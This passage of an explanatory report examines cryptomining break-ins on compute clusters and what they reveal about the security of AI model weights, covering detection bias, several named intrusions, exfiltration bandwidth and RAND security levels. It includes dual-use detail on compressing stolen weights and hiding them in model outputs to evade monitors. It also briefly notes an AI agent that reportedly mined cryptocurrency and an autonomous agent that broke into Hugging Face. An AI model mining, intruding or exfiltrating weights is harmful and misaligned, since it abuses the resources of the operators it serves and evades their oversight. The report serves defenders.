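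Mining uses power, slows down other people's jobs and raises bills for as long as it runs, while someone who copies files once may leave only a few log entries. This difference in visibility alone can make miners look like the majority of intruders.

Suppose 100 intruders break into a group of clusters, 30 to mine cryptocurrency and 70 to steal data. The owners discover 90% of the miners and 10% of the data thieves. They then know of 27 miners and 7 data thieves, so miners make up 79% of the known cases even though they are only 30% of the intruders.

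The distortion depends on how much easier miners are to find than other intruders, not on how many the owners find overall:

> known miners ÷ other known intruders = (all miners ÷ all other intruders) × (discovery rate for miners ÷ discovery rate for others)

In the example, miners are nine times as likely to be discovered, which turns a ratio of 30 to 70 into 27 to 7. The same formula can be run backwards on Google's figures:

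| Mining's share of known cases | True share if miners are 3 times as likely to be found | True share if miners are 9 times as likely to be found |
|---|---|---|
| 86% (2021) | 67% | 41% |
| 65% (2023) | 39% | 17% |
| 59% (first half of 2024) | 32% | 14% |

Nobody has measured how much easier miners are to find than other intruders, so the last two columns only illustrate the range. The 2024 figure is not very robust. If half of the intruders had been miners, they would have made up 59% of the known cases if they were only 1.4 times as likely as other intruders to be discovered.

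Google is likely to find miners more often than other intruders on its cloud. It recommends that customers set alerts for sudden jumps in usage, and its paid security service looks for the processor load that mining causes. Google also reimburses some of that service's customers for mining attacks the service misses, so those customers have a financial reason to report miners.

A count for one half-year also misses intruders who are discovered later. Google Cloud describes intruders linked to a Chinese state-sponsored group who collected source code for at least 18 months before anyone detected them. Another group, linked to Iran, kept its access to a victim for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data.

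Mandiant's 73% for data probably overstates data theft among all cloud break-ins, just as the 86% for mining probably overstates mining. ENISA found that victims rarely report cryptojacking. Many companies, however, are legally required to report stolen personal data, and they need investigators to find out what is missing.

Data thieves who extort their victims have to contact them to get paid, which reveals the theft. The 10% discovery rate in the example is therefore plausible only for spies and other thieves who never reveal what they took.

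### Kobalos: a break-in without a known purpose

The Kobalos backdoor shows how an intruder on a research cluster can avoid the signs that expose miners. ESET, which disclosed it in 2021, found it on research clusters, at a large Asian internet provider, at a North American security software maker and on several privately owned servers.

Kobalos let its operators access a machine's files, open a command line and pass connections from one infected server to another. On most infected machines, they had also altered the SSH program to capture users' logins, which they could then use to install Kobalos on other machines.

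None of this takes much processor time, so an owner who watched power use, job speeds or bills would have seen nothing odd. The program was small. Its operators could turn any infected server into a control server with a single command, so there was no single outside address for a firewall to block. When they broke into another cluster with a stolen login, that cluster's records would have shown what looked like a researcher starting work.

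Specialists uncovered the Kobalos malware by reverse-engineering it. ESET worked with CERN's security team and other organisations that were already dealing with attacks on research networks. ESET's analysts, M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, then found that infected servers respond differently to a particular kind of connection, and they scanned the internet for other servers that responded this way. Such a scan can find victims who have not noticed the infection.

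Kobalos is good evidence that a serious intrusion on a cluster can go unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that the operators wanted research data. ESET's analysts said its commands were too general to reveal an intention. None of the functions they listed mines cryptocurrency, but anyone with a command line can start a miner, and the operators might also have sold the logins. Kobalos therefore belongs under "unknown" in a count of motives. Leaving out such cases raises mining's share of the total, because mining software usually makes the motive obvious and few mining cases are classed as unknown.

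Kobalos can also be used to argue against the selection problem, since outside researchers found it, just as others found the Chinese and Iranian spies. Security companies have a strong incentive to look for espionage, because clients pay for protection against it and discoveries bring publicity. The discovery rate for spies may be well above 10% at companies that hire security firms, though it is probably lower at a university cluster with one or two administrators.

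### A miner that ran for four years

Some miners also take care to stay hidden. De Paz (2022), in *dhpcd*, described a campaign that the internet infrastructure company Akamai first recorded in April 2018 and that was still running in October 2022. The attackers guessed passwords on Linux servers and installed a Monero miner called dhpcd, a name easily mistaken for dhcpd, a standard Linux program.

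Akamai's sensors recorded 2,215 attacks from 843 IP addresses. About 80% of these were exit points of the Tor network, which hid the attackers' location. De Paz found 13 payment addresses in the attackers' software, each holding $150 to $160, so the attackers probably switched to a new one whenever they reached that amount. These addresses held only about $2,000 in total, but she assumed there were many more.

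The campaign lasted over four years, but no single server is known to have mined unnoticed for that long. Akamai's sensors detected the campaign at the start, although it attracted little public discussion. The attackers disguised the program's name, their location and their income, but apparently not the load on the processor. They also shut down other programs that were using a lot of memory, which an attentive owner might have noticed.

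Still, owners surely find far fewer than 90% of miners on servers that nobody watches. If owners in the earlier example found 45% of miners and still found 10% of data thieves, miners would make up 66% of known cases instead of 79%. Missing more miners therefore reduces the distortion, but it disappears only if miners are as hard to find as data thieves.

### Servers that anyone can find

Mining may be the usual motive for breaking into poorly protected servers, as Google's analysts thought in 2021. They reasoned that an attacker who mines on a machine instead of copying its data probably found it by scanning Google's range of internet addresses, not by choosing a particular customer. According to their report, as quoted in ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*, the fastest break-in came less than 30 minutes after the customer started the machine.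 Almost 75% of the cases involved poor security practices or vulnerable third-party software.

A half-hour-old server usually contains little worth stealing, but its processor is as good for mining as any other. Few data thieves can have gone undetected on such machines, so the high share of miners in this group is credible. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a cluster full of unpublished research, especially when an intruder enters with a particular scientist's key. The share also depends on how the analysts ruled out data theft as the aim. If they relied mainly on finding a miner, they could have missed an intruder who also stole data.

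### More than one motive

Many intruders have several motives, which makes counts of motives less useful. The shares in Google's 2021 snapshot add up to 104%, so intruders must have used at least one of the 50 machines for more than one purpose.

The attackers behind Kinsing, a family of mining malware, have sought both computing time and logins. In the second quarter of 2024 they guessed weak passwords on exposed databases and used the machines to mine Monero, according to Google Cloud. A few months earlier, Google Cloud had reported that Kinsing attackers were exploiting a Linux flaw to collect logins for many cloud providers. An owner who found only the miner would have recorded the break-in as mining, even if the attackers had also stolen logins.

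Miners can also sell their access to others. Google Cloud found that intruders often sold logins for compromised cloud machines for a couple of dollars each. A buyer may want data even if the first intruder wanted only computing time, and the owner may never realise that there was a second one.

An intruder can also use mining to hide spying. In November 2020, Microsoft reported that Bismuth, a state-backed group known for espionage, had installed Monero miners at companies and government institutions in France and Vietnam. Microsoft thought the miners helped the group by making its intrusions look like ordinary crime, which defenders treat as less urgent. In the French grid case, the insider instead planted signs of an outside attack to hide his mining.

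Spies probably seldom install a miner as a decoy, because it draws attention to an intrusion they would rather keep hidden. The intruders who collected source code for 18 months would have gained little from a decoy. It makes more sense for a spy who expects the owner to find something and hopes investigators will stop looking once they find the miner.

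## What does a miner on an AI cluster say about the safety of model weights?

A miner on an AI cluster shows that someone was able to run a program there without permission. Owners can interpret this in three ways. The reassuring interpretation is that people who install miners are opportunists who want processor time and ignore model weights. The worrying one is that anyone able to start a miner, especially with administrator rights, could often have copied the model too. The sceptical one is that weight thieves are different people who use different methods, so owners can learn little about them from finding a miner.

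### Do miners ignore the weights?

Miners have good reason not to steal model weights, since a stolen model earns nothing until the thief finds a buyer or enough GPUs to run it. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers, who mined on AI clusters through the Ray framework, could access companies' own models on some machines, but nobody has shown that they took any.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers also stole database passwords, searched for keys to Amazon's cloud, and added their own login key to machines so that they could return. One of their remote-control sessions stayed open for 22 hours. Keys are small and easy to sell, so a mining crew can collect them with almost no extra effort. The intruders on one LiteLLM gateway did so before they prepared it for mining.

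Miners can also pass their access to others, as some groups do in LLMjacking, the resale of stolen access to AI models. A miner's lack of interest in the weights therefore protects their owner only as long as the miner doesn't share that access.

The clearest case of thieves who wanted computing power and also reached model weights involves Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that intruders were using its internal credentials. On 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider and ran "an unauthorized workload", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The aim was LLMjacking, the unauthorized use of someone else's AI models, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The intruders also reached fragments of datasets and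 unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

The case counts against the reassuring reading, because criminals who came for something they could resell quickly reached model weights. These reports don't say whether the workload mined anything, or whether the intruders wanted the weights or came across them while looking for keys. Weights from an unfinished model are usually worth less than those from a finished one.

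### When does running a job give access to the weights?

A training job usually reads the model from the cluster's shared storage. Simple clusters run every job under the same account, so a miner submitted as a job can open the same files as the training run.

When users have separate accounts, the storage system checks each account's permissions, so a miner running under an intern's account can't open files that belong to the team training the model. Administrator rights on a compute node usually remove that protection, because an administrator can act as any user whose job runs there and can read the job's memory.

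A machine that stores no model weights may still store a key that gives access to them. Programs often keep keys in their settings so that they can fetch files without a person typing a password, and Lumelsky and Elbaz found cloud credentials in the settings and command lines of programs on compromised machines. With such a key, a thief may be able to download the model directly from cloud storage to their own computer, and the download would not appear in the cluster's outbound traffic.

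The Fireworks case shows how one key can expose other systems. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. An intruder also used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts.

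Encrypting stored weights prevents someone who copies the files without the key from using them. It does much less against someone who controls the machine where the model runs, because a GPU needs the weights in readable form to compute with them. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights stay in GPU memory for long periods while a model serves customers, often on hardware that another company owns. It proposes breaking up and shuffling the weights in memory to make a raw copy harder to use.

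Confidential computing goes further by blocking even the machine's administrator from accessing memory. Current AI chips provide it only in part. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected area of the main processor, and that manufacturers do not plan for physical attacks.

Some developers try to let people run jobs on a cluster without being able to read the weights. The AI company Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 to give researchers tools that don't require direct access to the weights, to make any direct access temporary and subject to a colleague's approval, and to set out fake weights as bait for intruders. Finding a miner in a cluster built this way would be much weaker evidence that an intruder could reach the real weights. These measures work only if they cover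 every copy, and according to the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

The warning is therefore correct for clusters where jobs share an account or storage keys are left exposed, and usually correct where the intruder has administrator rights on a machine that is using the model, but it is wrong about a miner confined to an account or machine that cannot reach the weights.

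### A trickle and a terabyte

Mining differs from weight theft most in how little data it sends out. In the recordings by Shi and colleagues, a Monero miner and its pool exchanged about 41 packets a minute. If every packet were 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum, that would be 8.2 kilobits per second, or 89 megabytes a day. A thousand nodes with separate connections would use at most 8.2 megabits per second, and a relay could combine their traffic into one much smaller stream.

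A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours.

A thief could shrink the model first. Companies need compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on a billion tokens (pieces of words), about 0.01% of the original training data, it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. At the same rate, the trillion-weight model would shrink to 144 gigabytes.

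| Outbound speed | One terabyte | Compressed to 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |
| 8.2 kilobits per second (one miner, at most) | 31 years | 4.4 years |

The right-hand column assumes that very large models compress as well as a small one. Brown and colleagues think very large models may compress even better, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight, because a 70-billion-weight model changed little when they compressed it that far. But they based this on how closely the numbers matched, not on how well the model worked afterwards. A 7-billion-weight model scored only 48.5% on the knowledge test at 1.52 bits per weight, though they had given it much less retraining.

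A cap of one megabit per second would lengthen a theft from 2.2 hours to 93 days, or about two weeks with compression. It wouldn't slow a single mining connection, which needs less than a hundredth of that bandwidth. Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it limits outbound traffic to make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual use of the network. The company expects the limits to become low enough that even an attacker with wide access to its systems would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed.

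Slower theft helps because it gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who hides pieces of the model inside answers to fake customers:

> days needed = compressed size of the model ÷ (output per user per day × number of fake users × share of the output that can hide data)
>
> chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the model 16-fold cuts the time to about six days and raises the chance of success to 94%.

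A cap also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A million such users receive 30 gigabytes a day, or about a terabyte a month. A service that sends images or video needs a much higher cap. No realistic cap protects small secrets such as keys and training code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of a developer's most valuable ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

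Power readings, by contrast, can reveal a large mining operation on idle machines but are hardly affected by copying a model. The thousand nodes mining Monero in the earlier example used 10,800 kilowatt-hours a day in their processors alone. Sending a terabyte takes 2.2 hours, and even if that kept both processors of one such node fully busy, they would use about one kilowatt-hour. Compressing the model first would take more computing and might leave a trace in the scheduler's records.

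### Which controls work against which theft?

| Control | Against mining | Against weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | Stops many stolen passwords and login keys, but not someone using a control panel that needs no login | The same, and it doesn't stop insiders or thieves with a program's storage key |
| List of allowed destinations | Strong, unless the miner has a relay on an allowed machine | Useful, unless the thief can upload to an allowed service |
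| Cap on outbound traffic | Almost none | Strong when the cap is low for the size of the model, but no help if he downloads it directly from cloud storage |
| Job quotas | Limit the loss per account | Almost none, since copying can take one short job |
| Power monitoring | Good on idle nodes, weak on busy ones | Almost none |
| Encrypted weights | None | Strong for stolen files, weak if the thief can get the key or read the memory of a running model |

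A second login factor and a list of allowed destinations for outgoing traffic help against theft of both computing time and model weights, so they are the obvious first steps for a small operator. A second factor might also have slowed the intruders who moved between European supercomputers in 2020 using researchers' unlocked keys, because a stolen key alone would not have let them in.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests a stricter rule for servers that answer customers' requests, allowing them to send messages only in reply to incoming ones. This would also stop an ordinary miner, which has to open the connection to its pool.

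### Are weight thieves different people?

The way models have leaked so far gives the sceptical reading good support. The American research organisation RAND (2024) counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks are thought to have come from people who had received copies legitimately, not from intruders on a cluster.

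Rivals can also copy much of what a model does by training their own model on its answers. This method, called distillation, requires no access to the model's weights or the GPUs it runs on. US agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese AI companies had distilled models including Claude, GPT and Gemini on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

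Weight thieves and miners can get in by the same methods. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, and miners routinely use some of them, such as guessing passwords, using exposed credentials, and exploiting unpatched software and bad configuration. A spy could also buy access from a miner. The lack of known spies on AI clusters is weak evidence that there are none, because quiet intruders are harder to discover than miners.

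A miner is better evidence about the owner's defences than about who else is interested. It shows that at least one route in was open, and a more capable attacker could have used it too.

### Miners in RAND's security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The classes don't depend on motive, so the right-hand column classifies the known miners by how they worked.

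| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Miners who fit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | People who try every open control panel on the internet |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick easy targets | Organised crews such as the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Employees and contractors such as Jonathan Khoo at CSIRO |
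| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Possibly spies who mine as cover, such as Bismuth |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None known |

RAND recommends requiring a second login factor from SL1 and keeping all encryption keys in a dedicated management system from SL2. At SL4, it adds output limits built into the hardware and, where available, confidential computing. If a group that scans the whole internet has started a miner on a machine with access to the weights, the system has failed at SL1 or SL2, and its owner can't expect it to stop a crime syndicate.

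A miner can be evidence of weak security, but finding none doesn't show that the weights are safe. The cluster may meet SL2, or its owner may not have looked, and neither would show whether it meets SL4. A cluster where an employee installed a miner may still be well protected against outsiders, since RAND's levels don't cover insiders until SL3.

When RAND's experts rated attacks, they counted one as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions didn't count, so a miner on such a device wouldn't either.

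The main update to the top level is a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues from March 2026. They describe attackers comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public, working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion. The standard would keep the weights in enclaves, which are sealed sections of a network that has no outside connection. Only digitally signed software that has passed testing could run there, and hardware would limit what leaves. An ordinary miner could not start in an enclave or reach a mining pool. Most experiments by AI models would run outside the enclaves, so a miner running among those experiments would have no direct access to the weights.

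The draft's goal is to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. But large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

IFP, an American think tank, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If a mining crew can use such agents to search a cluster for valuable files, the difference in skill between miners and weight thieves will matter less.

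### Do developers treat stolen computing as a harm?

AI security policies mostly concern what an attacker could learn, copy or alter. The table of risks and safeguards in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. It names theft and modification of weights as dangers, but not theft of computing. Thiergart and colleagues list models, research, inputs and outputs as the assets to protect, but not processor time itself. RAND's 2024 study deals only with weights.

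For Anthropic, the omission follows from the policy's purpose of preventing catastrophes. A stolen model could help someone build a weapon, whereas a stolen GPU-hour costs a few dollars. The company recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, and security roughly at SL4 for more dangerous models. The SL4 recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

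Compute theft is arguably still a safety problem. RAND notes that to misuse a model, someone with stolen weights needs only its architecture and enough computing power to run it. An attacker who controls another company's GPUs already has the computing power, and no provider is watching how they use it. The argument is limited because many attackers could easily rent GPUs instead.

Measures against weight theft may also catch miners. Anthropic plans to collect records of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. A contractor who mined like Khoo, or an agent that mined as ROME reportedly did, would then be more likely to be noticed. Anthropic's existing ASL-3 safeguards are meant to protect weights from non-state attackers, but in May 2025 the company removed the requirement that they stop sophisticated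 insiders.

### What to do after finding a miner

An operator should treat the miner as a sign of a break-in of unknown extent. Deleting it and restarting the machine stops the mining but may destroy evidence, since some of the miners on Ray clusters ran only in memory. It is better to cut the machine off from the network, copy its memory and disks, and save logs from other systems that the intruder couldn't alter.

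The next step is to find out how and when the intruder got in, which may have been long before the mining began. The operator then needs a list of everything the miner's account or machine could reach, including shared storage, other jobs and keys stored in program settings. If model weights are on that list, the storage system's records should show who read them.

Traffic records can narrow down what the intruder took. If only three gigabytes of outbound traffic since the break-in remain unexplained, a one-terabyte model almost certainly didn't leave by that route, even heavily compressed, but passwords and source code could have. The operator has to check downloads from cloud storage separately, because they may never have passed through the cluster.

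Every key the intruder could reach needs replacing, even if nobody can prove it was copied. Fireworks revoked affected credentials in bulk, isolated infected systems and suspended self-service dataset transfers. Customers may have to act too. Notion, a workplace software company, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it had stored there, Greig reports.

The operator should also compare models and programs with clean copies, since an intruder may have altered them instead of stealing them. If investigators use AI, they shouldn't send the stolen keys in the evidence to an outside provider. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff ran their analysis with a model on the company's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company.

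Early findings about a break-in may be too optimistic. As of 9 October, Fireworks had confirmed only that intruders had reached internal keys, and it saw no sign that account or model data had leaked. By 9 November, after the second break-in, its list of affected data included billing records, parts of datasets and unfinished weights.
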